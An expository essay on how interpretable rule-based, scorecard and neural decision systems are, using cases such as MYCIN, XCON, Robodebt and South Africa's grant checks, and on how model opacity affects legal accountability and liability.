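Ordyniak and colleagues find that a list of if-then rules is harder to analyse than a tree, although people usually think of the list as simpler. A tree sends each applicant down one path, but the rules in a list can overlap, and a change that avoids one rule may trigger another. They prove that the smallest change that would alter a decision is quick to find for a tree but hard to find for rule lists and unordered sets of rules. Even when no rule has more than three conditions, it can be hard to tell whether a set of rules treats every possible applicant the same.

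The difficulty depends on how many rules there are. Ordyniak and colleagues also show that a computer can answer such questions efficiently when there are only a few rules, even if there are many facts. The bank's program has only one rule, so questions about it can clearly be answered efficiently.

Combining simple models can cause the same problem. In an ensemble, several models vote on a decision. A person can trace an applicant's path through one decision tree, but not through hundreds at once. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir et al., 2025) proves that ensembles can be hard to explain even if every model in them is tiny. An ensemble of a few trees is still manageable, but an ensemble of just two linear models is already hard to explain.

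Two scorecards together can be much harder to analyze than one. Suppose one requires at least 50 points, and the other gives the same points for the same facts but requires at most 50. Only people with exactly 50 points pass both. Finding a combination of facts whose points add up to an exact total is a well-known hard problem when the numbers are large.

The question is also harder if the bank wants facts that make a refusal likely rather than certain. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that the smallest such set can be hard to find even for a decision tree. On the four-line scorecard, 7 of the 8 combinations with high debts lead to refusal. If we add the true fact that the applicant has missed no payments, 4 combinations remain and only 3 lead to refusal. Because an extra fact can make the refusal look more or less likely, a program can't find a good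 set just by dropping facts one at a time.

This problem doesn't arise when the question is about the model as a whole. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) shows that, averaged over all applicants, knowing an extra fact never makes the model's decisions harder to predict. A program can therefore start with all the facts and remove them one at a time until removing any other would bring accuracy below the required level. This is quick even for a neural network if the program takes its average over a fixed set of records, such as last year's applications. A supervisor could use the result to see which facts largely determine the bank's decisions, but it wouldn't explain why the bank refused the woman.

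### Symbolic and numerical models

*Transparency in safety-critical systems*, a forum post from 2013, describes a common view that logic-based systems are typically more transparent than statistical ones. But the longer article it summarises, MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), quotes a passage that groups linear models, which are statistical, with rule systems and decision trees as easy to interpret. The Dutch data protection authority similarly counts small regressions as insightful, along with small trees and small sets of rules.

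The four properties of the 35% rule explain why. A short scorecard has all four, even though it is a numerical model.

| Model | Do the parts have names? | Do few parts bear on one case? | Do the steps give the reason? | Can someone trace the effects of one change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 35% rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scorecard with 4 lines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decision tree with 1,023 questions | Yes | Yes | Yes, though some steps may be irrelevant | Yes, for applicants who reach the question |
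| Scorecard with 500 lines | Yes | No | Yes, but they are too long to read | Yes |
| Hundreds of trees that vote | Yes | No | Only for each tree separately | Only with difficulty |
| Large neural network | Only the inputs and the output | No | No | No |

SCHUFA's new 12-criteria score is a real example of a numerical model that a customer can follow. Even a model that contains neural networks can keep some of these advantages. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies models that calculate a separate score for each fact and add the scores up. Each score can come from its own small neural network. If every fact has only a few possible values, such as "under a year", "one to three years" and "more than three years" in the job, a program can list the score for each value and treat the model as a scorecard. It can then quickly find the smallest change and the smallest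 sufficient reason. If the facts can take any value, both are hard to find when neural networks calculate the scores.

An additive model cannot treat one fact differently depending on another. In the two-unit network, an extra month in the job counts for more or less depending on the woman's debts. An additive model could give each month a different value, but that value would have to be the same for everyone, whatever their debts.

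Whether a model is symbolic or numerical is therefore only a rough guide to whether people can understand it. Its form and length matter more, and they can matter differently to different people. With a 500-line scorecard, the bank's programmer can trace the effect of any change, and a supervisor's computer can find the smallest change that would reverse each refusal. An applicant who received all 500 lines would still need someone to pick out the few she could do something about.

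## Where do rule-based systems fall short?

A person can understand every word of a short program and still not know why a line is there. Most people can guess why a bank's 35% rule counts debts against an applicant. The reasons for rules that draw on specialist knowledge are harder to guess, as researchers found in the 1970s with a medical program they had designed to explain itself.

### Rules without reasons

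Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, an early expert system, to help doctors identify infections and choose antibiotics. It contained several hundred if-then rules. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, define expert systems as programs that solve problems with a large stock of knowledge about one field, and they think such programs often succeed because the field is narrow.

When MYCIN requested a fact, such as whether a patient had weakened defences against infection, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply and the conclusion that rule would support. Typing WHY again showed the next rule in the chain. In one consultation, the chain led from weakened defences to a suppressed immune system, then to steroid treatment, and finally to the bacteria that might be causing the patient's meningitis. Typing HOW showed which rule and which earlier answer had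 led to a conclusion.

These answers came from the program's actual steps, so they didn't have the problems of SHAP and LIME. But William Clancey found that they weren't enough when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, he gives the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but neither fact is in the program. If a doctor asked why MYCIN hadn't recommended tetracycline, it could only cite the rule.

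The missing reason matters most in unusual cases. Suppose a seven-year-old has a life-threatening infection and only the forbidden drug would work. A doctor who knows that the rule is there because the drug stains children's teeth can decide that saving the child is worth the damage, but someone who knows only the rule can't tell whether breaking it would stain her teeth or kill her.

Other reasons were missing from the rules too. One rule applied to patients who were over 17 and alcoholic. Its writers included the age condition because they assumed that children weren't alcoholics, but the rule didn't state this. MYCIN also tried rules in the order they were entered, so sometimes it considered one disease before another only because somebody had typed in that rule first. The numbers were also hard to interpret. A rule might give E. coli a certainty of 0.4, which combined how likely the bacterium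 was with how serious it would be to overlook it. Wallis and Shortliffe add that a rule for combining two antibiotics didn't mention that the drugs work better together against certain serious infections.

Clancey reports that doctors often couldn't justify rules they believed and followed, or could do so only slowly and tentatively. Tetracycline, for example, affects bones the same way in every child, so a doctor who has learned the rule about prescribing it to children doesn't need to think about that effect again.

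The best reply to this objection is that programmers can record the reasons. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout points out that the knowledge that justifies a program is needed only while someone is writing it, so it never gets into the code. His solution was to have a computer write the program and record its decisions. Swartout (1983) describes this system, XPLAIN, which he applied to a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. XPLAIN worked out the program's detailed steps from medical facts and general principles of treatment. For example, low potassium and digitalis can both make the heart more prone to dangerous rhythms, so the program should reduce the dose when potassium is low. XPLAIN could give this reason to a doctor who asked why the program needed a potassium level.

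A rule-based system can give only the reasons that people have put into it, and somebody has to decide how much detail to include. Clancey notes that fully explaining the rule against giving tetracycline to young children would soon require the theory of chemical bonds, while most people are satisfied once they hear that the drug stains developing teeth. A reason can also be wrong even if the rule is right. Medical students learned to associate low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by imagining bacteria eating the glucose. The association still holds, although research has discredited that explanation.

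In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) suggests recording what was wrong with the previous version of a rule instead of trying to prove the new one correct. For example, a bank could note that it lowered its debt limit from 40% to 35% after too many borrowers fell behind. The supervisor could check that claim against the bank's records. Clancey also came to think that whether a system is a "glass box" depends on the people who work with it as well as on its design.

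### Too many rules, and too many conditions

Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, used an expert system called XCON to check customers' orders and work out how the parts should fit together. Elliot Soloway, Judith Bachant and Keith Jensen reported in 1987 that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. XCON still worked well enough, but it was becoming harder to change.

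A programmer could read any one of those rules, but one rule could create the conditions for another, so she also had to know which other rules a change might affect. The 6,200 rules form more than 19 million pairs, and some effects involve three or more rules. MYCIN's builders had a similar experience with far fewer rules. Clancey recalls that they stopped thinking of rules as separate pieces that anyone could change and began to design the whole collection together.

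Digital responded by developing a stricter language for XCON, which required programmers to state more explicitly each rule's purpose and its place in the sequence of steps. Good organisation can make thousands of rules manageable for maintainers, but it probably helps outsiders less, because they would have to learn how the rules are organised before they could find the relevant ones.

Even carefully designed decision trees can contain irrelevant steps, like the question about home ownership in the earlier tree. The following tree checks whether an applicant has ever missed a payment and, if not, whether her debt payments exceed 35% of her income.

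| Path through the tree | Decision | Facts that guarantee the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Has missed a payment | Refuse | The missed payment |
| No missed payments, debts above 35% | Refuse | Debts above 35% |
| No missed payments, debts at most 35% | Approve | Both |

On the middle path, the applicant's clean payment record makes no difference, because the bank would also have refused her if she had missed a payment. The programmer can't delete the first question, since the bank needs it for other applicants. Asking about debts first wouldn't help either, because then the path for people with missed payments would contain an irrelevant condition about debts.

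Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, found the same problem in a textbook tree that used two measurements to tell circles from crosses. One of its three paths contained an unnecessary condition. They also list eleven books and surveys whose example trees have this fault. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) describes a path with five conditions, two of which were enough to determine the outcome. The tree came from software designed to produce small, interpretable trees.

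This problem is fairly easy to fix. Before the bank sends the letter, a program can go through the conditions one at a time and drop each one if the others still guarantee the decision, which it can check quickly. The program may not find the shortest possible reason, but every condition left in the letter will be necessary.

### Robodebt

The rule behind Australia's Robodebt scheme was simple enough for officials to work out on paper, but it still produced false debts that recipients often couldn't disprove.

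The Department of Human Services began the scheme in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments to people on benefits. Its computers compared the income people had reported with the tax office's records. Benefits depended on what someone earned each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for a longer period. According to an excerpt from the Royal Commission's account reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, anyone with a discrepancy had to explain it online. If they didn't reply or couldn't account for the difference, the system divided the total equally among the fortnights in that period.

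Suppose a woman works from July to December and earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight, or 26,000 dollars. In January she becomes a student, and until the end of June she earns nothing and receives a benefit of 600 dollars a fortnight. Under the invented rules here, she can earn 400 dollars a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents of it for every dollar above that. Averaging spreads her 26,000 dollars over all 26 fortnights of the year.

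| | Income per fortnight while on benefits | Benefit due per fortnight | Benefit due over 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she really earned | $0 | $600 | $7,800 |
| After averaging | $1,000 | $300 | $3,900 |

The system would therefore demand 3,900 dollars from someone who owed nothing. Whether it did so could depend on the dates her employer entered on a form. If the employer had told the tax office that she worked only from July to December, the system might have averaged her income over those months and found no debt.

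The example resembles a real case. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, quotes someone who worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student benefit. The system averaged those earnings over the whole year. Casual workers were also at risk, since about 53% of them had pay that varied between pay periods in 2014. Averaging could also err in their favour. Under the rules in the example, someone who earned 800 dollars one fortnight and nothing the next would lose 200 dollars of benefit, but averaging would give 400 dollars for each fortnight and no reduction.

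People could correct the error if they knew about the averaging and still had their old payslips, but the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year. A person who saw only two different income totals could easily conclude that she had made a mistake years earlier.

The Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), but the government didn't announce an end to debts based solely on averaging until November 2019. The Royal Commission into the scheme found that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. Commissioner Catherine Holmes calls it a "patently unreliable methodology" in her preface, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). A court approved a further class-action settlement in June 2026, and SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's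 largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than 2.4 billion Australian dollars. About 125,000 people are due compensation, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

The rule itself made the error easy to prove, but only for people who knew the rule and had the evidence to challenge its result. Once someone knows that the system divides by 26, a few payslips are enough to show what went wrong. Finding a similar error in a neural network could take much longer.

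### What counts as income?

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand a month to adults with little or no income. The state checks who qualifies by adding up the money that enters an applicant's bank account each month. If the total is above 624 rand, the applicant does not get the grant for that month.

Daily Maverick's *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (2026) gives the example of an unemployed person who collects money from relatives for an aunt's funeral. The money is spent on the funeral, but the computer counts it as income. The same can happen with a loan, or with money received for a neighbour who has no bank account.

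People usually find explicit rules easier to understand because the parts have names, but here a name misled them. An applicant who read that her "income" must not exceed 624 rand would think she qualified, not knowing that the program used the word to mean something else. Even an applicant who knew why the program had refused her could do little about it, because the regulations didn't allow new evidence in an appeal.

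The state also checked applicants against government databases, which were often out of date. In the grant's first weeks in 2020, the state rejected 3.3 million applications, 2.1 million of them because the applicant appeared in the unemployment insurance database. allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa* reports that the agency later said up to 85% of those 2.1 million rejections, or nearly 1.8 million, may have been wrong. The rule was clear in refusing anyone who had another source of support, but the records didn't show who had one.

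On 23 January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled that the regulations on the bank and database checks were unconstitutional. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Twala (2025) held that income means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. He also struck down the ban on new evidence in appeals, which the government had already conceded was too restrictive. He accepted that the state needs safeguards against fraud, but found that it was using these checks to reduce the number of people who received the grant.

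The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, a lawyer for the Treasury defended the checks and said that in a system of this size "some compromises have to be made". A lawyer for the department and the agency admitted that outdated records could wrongly exclude people, but argued that having staff process applications from about 15 million people would cause "administrative paralysis". According to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*, the court reserved judgment and has yet to rule.

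The case also shows an advantage of explicit rules. The High Court could trace many of the wrongful refusals to the meaning of one word and supply a better definition. If a trained network had learned to reject people who received deposits, the court would have had no word to redefine. But the new definition doesn't tell a computer which deposits are for funerals. The state could ask applicants about the deposits that led to a refusal, which would need far fewer staff than reviewing every application.

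### Can readable models replace black boxes?

Better rules could have prevented the problems described so far. It is less clear whether a short, readable model can do everything a large trained one can.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that where mistakes can seriously harm people, developers should build interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. One of her reasons is that the explanations can be inaccurate. If an explanation of a bank's black-box lending model matched it in every case, the explanation would itself be a complete model, and the bank could use it instead. If it matches in only nine cases out of ten, one applicant in ten may get a false reason and have no way of knowing.

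The usual objection is that readable models make more mistakes. Rudin replies that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and that when there are many good models, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Her best-known example is COMPAS, the secret reoffending score, which can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. An algorithm called CORELS produced the following list from Florida records:

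- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list and COMPAS are both right roughly two times in three on those records. A defendant can check the list against his age and criminal record, but a clerk's mistake among the more than 100 answers on a COMPAS form could go unnoticed. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, found a wrong answer on his form after a parole board turned him down, but he couldn't show how much it had affected his score because the formula was secret.

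This comparison is strong evidence against COMPAS, but weaker evidence against black boxes in general. COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret, and the formula may not be very complicated. COMPAS is also wrong a third of the time, so matching it is not a demanding test. The list treats young men more harshly than young women of the same age, though its readers can at least see that. It also predicts arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol.

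More recent evidence comes from tabular data, meaning records with named columns such as age and income. In a 2025 paper, Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model, which give each fact its own score, with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Other researchers have been more interested in finding the most accurate model, readable or not. In a 2022 paper, Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux tested models on 45 medium-sized tables and found that large ensembles of trees did better than neural networks. In January 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that TabPFN, a neural network they had trained in advance on artificial tables, beat earlier methods on tables with up to 10,000 rows.

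Together, these results suggest that readable models are often competitive on tabular data but can't be expected to be the most accurate every time. The size of any accuracy gap matters. If a bank decides on 100,000 applications a year, one percentage point of accuracy means 1,000 more correct decisions, and the people affected might well prefer those to a clearer letter explaining the decision. But the bank can't know whether there is a gap until it has tried to build a good readable model. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, says that most people don't even try. She has proposed requiring organisations to at least report how accurate an interpretable model would have been.

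### Language and images

No short list of rules comes close to the best neural networks at translating text or recognising what is in a photograph. SYSTRAN spent decades writing dictionaries and grammar rules for its translation software, which Google used for many languages until 2007. Google then switched to statistical models, and in 2016 it began to replace those with neural networks.

Rule-based systems fall short partly because some inputs mean little on their own. A loan application might contain 20 facts, each of which a person can judge. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and no single number shows whether the picture contains a dog. If the dog moves a little to the left, nearly all the numbers around it change while the correct answer stays the same, so a rule about any particular pixel is useless. Words are more meaningful than pixels, but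 their meaning still depends on the words around them. "Bank", for example, can mean a lender or the side of a river.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* describes image classification and handwriting recognition as low-stakes tasks, for which black boxes are more acceptable. But image classification can be high-stakes, as when a doctor uses it to look for cancer. For such tasks, Rudin and others have built neural networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. A program that identifies birds might show that it matched a bird's beak with one in a training photograph, and an expert can then judge whether the match is sensible. But a neural network still measures the similarity, and it may treat two pictures as alike because of their lighting when a person would compare the shapes. These models make part of the reasoning visible, but they are much harder to follow than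 a four-line list.

### When a trained system writes the rules

A bank could also ask a language model to write a program for judging loans, instead of letting the model judge them. People may not understand how the model wrote the program, but if the result is the 35% rule, the bank's programmer can read it, test it with an applicant at exactly 35%, and correct any mistakes. Once the bank uses the program, the decisions depend only on the code.

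FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, works in a similar way. A language model writes many short programs, another program scores their results, and the model tries to improve on the best ones. For a problem about sets of points, FunSearch found a solution larger than any mathematicians had known. Because the solution came as a short program rather than just a list of points, mathematicians could study how it worked and find patterns in it.

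A formal proof can cover every case, including those that nobody thought to test. Programmers write such proofs in a language that a computer can check, such as Lean. A small program verifies each step, so it catches any mistake, whether a person or a neural network wrote the proof. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote Lean proofs for three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People could rely on these proofs without trusting the network or knowing how it had found them.

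People had first translated the problems into Lean by hand, which still required care because the checker can't verify that a formal statement matches what people meant. Someone could have correctly proved that South Africa's program refused the grant exactly when deposits exceeded 624 rand, and the state would still have counted funeral money as income.

Language models also make it easy to produce more code than anyone can review. A bank that accepted 6,200 rules from a model would have XCON's problem, and nobody at the bank would ever have known why the rules were there. The model could write a reason beside each rule, but the bank would have to check the reasons too, since a model's explanation of its own work can be wrong.

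A proof can be correct and still impossible for people to understand. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a search program, not a neural network, to solve a problem about colouring whole numbers red or blue. No three numbers that fit Pythagoras's formula a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, could all be the same colour. The program showed that such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. A computer has checked it, so mathematicians can be confident that the answer is right, but they still can't explain why the limit falls where it does.

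## How does each kind of opacity affect accountability?

A computer can check a proof that people can't read, but it can't check a bank's decision to refuse a loan in the same way, because whether the decision was right depends on facts people may dispute and on legal standards of fairness. If the decision was wrong, someone has to be held accountable.

### Who answers to whom

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European institutions, but *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) applies his model to decisions that organisations make with algorithms.

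Bovens includes consequences because an actor that risks none is merely providing information. A consequence can be a fine, a resignation or bad publicity, and the forum doesn't have to impose it. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a mistake and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. Bovens also argues that transparency isn't enough for accountability, because publishing information doesn't oblige anyone in particular to examine it.

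When a bank refuses a loan, the bank is the actor, which chose the model and can pay for its mistakes. The applicant can ask questions but can't fine the bank or overturn its decision, so she has to persuade a court, an ombudsman or the supervisor to take up her case. The bank depends on its programmers for much of its explanation.

### Where accountability breaks down

An applicant who doesn't know why the bank refused her can't tell whether she has grounds to complain. Courts act only when someone brings them a case, so a mistake that nobody recognises may never reach court. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who couldn't find out how a computer calculated rental subsidies because the system was another firm's intellectual property. Someone in that position can only guess where an error might be.

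Even if people complain, the forum may lack the information to judge. Cobbe and colleagues also mention the Apple Card, which regulators investigated after customers complained that its algorithm gave men higher credit limits than women. Customers became suspicious by comparing their own limits with those of relatives and friends. New York's financial regulator could examine data on nearly 400,000 applicants, and in 2021 it reported that it had found no unlawful discrimination. Without such data, it could not have upheld the complaints or cleared the bank behind the card.

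If the developers don't understand the model, the bank can hand over everything it has and still fail to explain its decision. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who counts establishing facts and assigning causality among the tasks of accountability. A court can establish that the network refused the woman, but not why, so it can't judge whether the reason was good. The bank can't promise to fix the problem either, since retraining the network may only shift the error to someone else.

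| Who lacks understanding | What fails | Available substitutes | What remains missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | She can't tell whether she has a case, so no forum hears of the mistake. | An ombudsman who investigates for her, a new decision by a person, or checks on a random sample of refusals | She still doesn't know what to change before she applies again. |
| Regulator or court | It can't compare the system with a standard. | Audits, tests of outcomes, or a legal presumption against a company that withholds evidence | A presumption decides who loses the case but doesn't reveal what the system did. |
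| Developers | The bank can't give reasons it knows to be true or promise a repair. | Counterfactuals, records of who approved the model and why, compensation without proof of fault, or a readable model | Unless the bank switches to a readable model, nobody can follow how it reaches its decisions. |

Cobbe and colleagues consider records especially useful. Their approach comes from English administrative law, in which courts review how a public body reached a decision, from the first plans to the effects. Applied to an algorithm, this means recording why an organisation wanted the system, how it chose the data, what its tests found and what it did about complaints. Suppose the bank's managers learned from a test that the network refused many reliable borrowers who had recently changed jobs, and approved the network anyway. A court could judge the managers' decision without understanding the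 network's weights.

Organisations often don't keep such records because nobody thinks they are relevant, a problem that Cobbe and colleagues call unwitting opacity. They also warn that an organisation can provide too much, burying the important document among thousands of others, either on purpose or because it hasn't considered what the forum needs. Even excellent records of how the bank chose its network wouldn't show whether the bank was right to refuse this applicant.

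### Does a learning machine leave nobody responsible?

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is justly responsible. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose what to do.

With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the operator by describing what the machine will do. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down his house, he is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. But a machine that changes its behaviour as it learns may do something that no manual describes and that neither the manufacturer nor the operator could have predicted.

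Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that learns from the movements of the people who use it. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible average, but it couldn't have predicted or prevented this wait, because the lift had changed its own settings since the sale.

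Matthias thinks that symbolic systems cause much less difficulty, because people can inspect the stored facts and rules and correct them. They can only test a neural network from outside. Systems that learn while in use cause even more difficulty, because test results may no longer apply once the system has changed, and they learn partly by making mistakes. He doesn't think society can do without these systems, because simple programs can't handle tasks such as medical diagnosis or planetary exploration.

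The usual reply is that the people who chose to use the machine remain answerable for that choice. The manufacturer decided to sell a lift that experiments on its passengers, even though it didn't decide to strand the executive. Matthias partly accepts this in a footnote, saying the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He distinguishes this from responsibility for the wait itself, and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell.

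An expert group set up by the European Commission took a similar position in 2019. It saw no need to give machines legal personality, because people or existing organisations can and should answer for the harm machines cause (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022, *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*). One way to achieve this is strict liability, under which someone who uses a dangerous thing for their own purposes pays for any harm it causes. The victim doesn't have to prove that anyone behaved badly.

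The reply works well for compensation but leaves two of Matthias's problems unsolved. An engineer who took every reasonable precaution doesn't deserve blame just because her employer has to pay. Payment is also, in Bovens's terms, a consequence without an explanation, so the executive may be compensated without anyone learning why the lift didn't come.

The size of the gap depends on the machine and on the alternatives. A bank's network typically stays the same between rounds of retraining, so the bank can test the version it will use. If a readable scorecard would work about as well, the bank also can't claim it had no choice but to use the network. A hospital that needs software to recognise cancer cells has a better excuse, because no short list of rules can do that.

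Having an expert approve every result doesn't always solve the accountability problem. Matthias describes a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. If a pathologist could check each diagnosis, the hospital wouldn't need the program.

### France's limit on self-revising algorithms

French law requires people to control changes to an algorithm's rules. In June 2018 France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel (2018), reviewed a law that let public authorities base decisions about individuals solely on an algorithm. Opponents of the law argued that a self-learning algorithm could revise its own rules, so an authority wouldn't know which rules it had applied.

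In decision 2018-765 DC, the court upheld the law but attached limits that correspond closely to Bovens's model. The authority must state that it used an algorithm and describe its main features to anyone affected who asks. People must be able to appeal within the administration, which can't decide the appeal by algorithm alone. If the case goes to court, the judge can demand details of the algorithm. An authority also can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that uses sensitive data, such as someone's health or political opinions.

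The Conseil constitutionnel ruled that an authority can't use an algorithm as the sole basis for a decision if it can't describe how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret. The EU's Court of Justice was later less strict with companies in case C-203/22, letting a court or authority weigh their trade secrets in private.

The court also said that the authority must understand and control its algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain "in detail and in an intelligible form" how it treated the person concerned. It concluded that a learning algorithm that can revise its own rules can't be the sole basis for a decision unless the authority controls and validates the revisions.

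This closes much of Matthias's gap for French public authorities, because an official has to approve each new version and can't later blame the machine for changing itself. The ruling doesn't specify what that official must check. An authority could retrain a neural network every month, look at its error rate and approve it without knowing why the network refuses anyone. That might satisfy the rule on revisions, but probably not the duty to explain, which applies even to an algorithm that never changes. An authority that wants to fully automate its decisions would therefore take a risk by using a neural network that nobody can explain.

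The ruling covers only public authorities, and only decisions that rest on an algorithm alone. It wouldn't protect the woman whose bank refused her, or a benefit claimant whose caseworker approves whatever the computer recommends.

### Easier proof for people who suffer harm

Matthias also imagines a robotic toy dog that learns to gallop because this saves its battery, and injures a child while running around the flat. In a claim for a defective product, the child's family traditionally has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

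That can still be very hard. Fernández Llorca and colleagues studied invented accidents involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools. They looked at the difficulties an expert would face even if the manufacturer provided its documentation, training data and logs. A network learns statistical patterns, which may not correspond to causes. It may behave unpredictably in an unfamiliar room, and it may have changed since the accident. Several firms may have contributed data, software or parts, so the family might not know whom to blame.

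The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes such claims easier. In the text it adopted, the European Parliament (2024) recognised that injured people have trouble gathering evidence, especially as products become more complex. The new rules will apply to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to the Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*.

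Mondaq's *Defective by design* explains how the burden of proof changes. The court presumes that a product was defective if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once the court accepts that the product was defective, it presumes that the defect caused the harm if such defects typically cause that kind of harm.

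Another presumption deals with opacity. If technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both, the claimant only needs to show that what she can't prove is likely. The court must then presume it, and the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise. The family would still need some evidence, such as a video of the robot galloping into the child, but wouldn't have to explain how its network had learned to gallop.

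The company that sold a product therefore bears more of the cost of not understanding it. A manufacturer whose engineers can explain the robot's behaviour has a better chance of rebutting the presumption, which gives it a financial reason to understand what it sells. The directive's preamble also addresses the situation that worried Matthias, stating that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

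But a court can award compensation on the basis of a presumption without anyone finding out what went wrong, so the next robot may cause the same harm. The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm, mainly injury and damage to property or data. The child could claim, but the executive who missed his meeting could not, because his loss was purely financial. The directive also wouldn't help someone whose only complaint was a refused loan.

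### Should machines meet a higher standard than people?

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in a 2019 paper that critics who demand explanations hold computers to a higher standard than people, an objection Vaassen discusses. Judges, committees and bureaucracies can be as hard to understand as software, yet people accept explanations of their decisions in terms of beliefs and goals. Zerilli and colleagues hold that algorithms shouldn't have to provide more.

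Psychology gives this argument some support, because people's accounts of their own decisions are sometimes wrong. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason. A loan officer may be just as unaware of what influenced her decision.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in a 2022 paper for a double standard, under which an algorithm should in some situations be more transparent than a person. They also discussed the implications for automated transport.

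One reason to agree with them is that people have long experience of each other's mistakes. A court knows that loan officers can be tired, careless or prejudiced, and knows what to ask them. It knows much less about how a network might go wrong, for example by recognising wolves from the snow around them, as the image classifier may have done. A faulty network can also make the same mistake about every applicant, while a bad loan officer affects only the people she deals with.

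But machines are easier to test than people. A supervisor can rerun loan applications through a network thousands of times with only the applicant's sex changed, whereas a loan officer can't forget an application and judge it afresh.

Vaassen partly avoids the dispute. He points out that an unexplained decision can stop people from planning their lives, whether a committee or a computer made it, so the duty to explain can be the same for both. He also sees a problem with asking for explanations in terms of beliefs and goals, since many philosophers deny that today's software has any. An algorithm's owner can still identify the factors that made a difference to a decision.

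The disagreement shrinks if we separate how detailed an explanation should be from how much evidence should support it. The woman needs roughly the same detail about a network's decision as about a loan officer's, for example that her debts were too high and by how much. But the bank should have to do more to show that the reason given for the network's decision is the real one, because the bank can run the tests and a court can't cross-examine the network as it would the officer.

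### Is reliability enough?

Some philosophers think that people can justifiably trust a system they don't understand if it is reliable. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed this idea for computer simulations in 2018. In their view, a simulation's results deserve trust if the process that produced them usually gives correct results. They describe four kinds of evidence for this:

- checks that the program does what its designers intended and agrees with the real world;
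- tests of whether the results hold up when the assumptions change;
- the record of similar simulations that succeeded or failed;
- the judgement of experts in the field.

Medicine is a comparable case. Vaassen cites the philosopher Alex John London, who points out that doctors use common treatments whose mechanisms neither they nor researchers fully understand. Doctors can use them responsibly because trials compare patients who received a treatment with patients who didn't.

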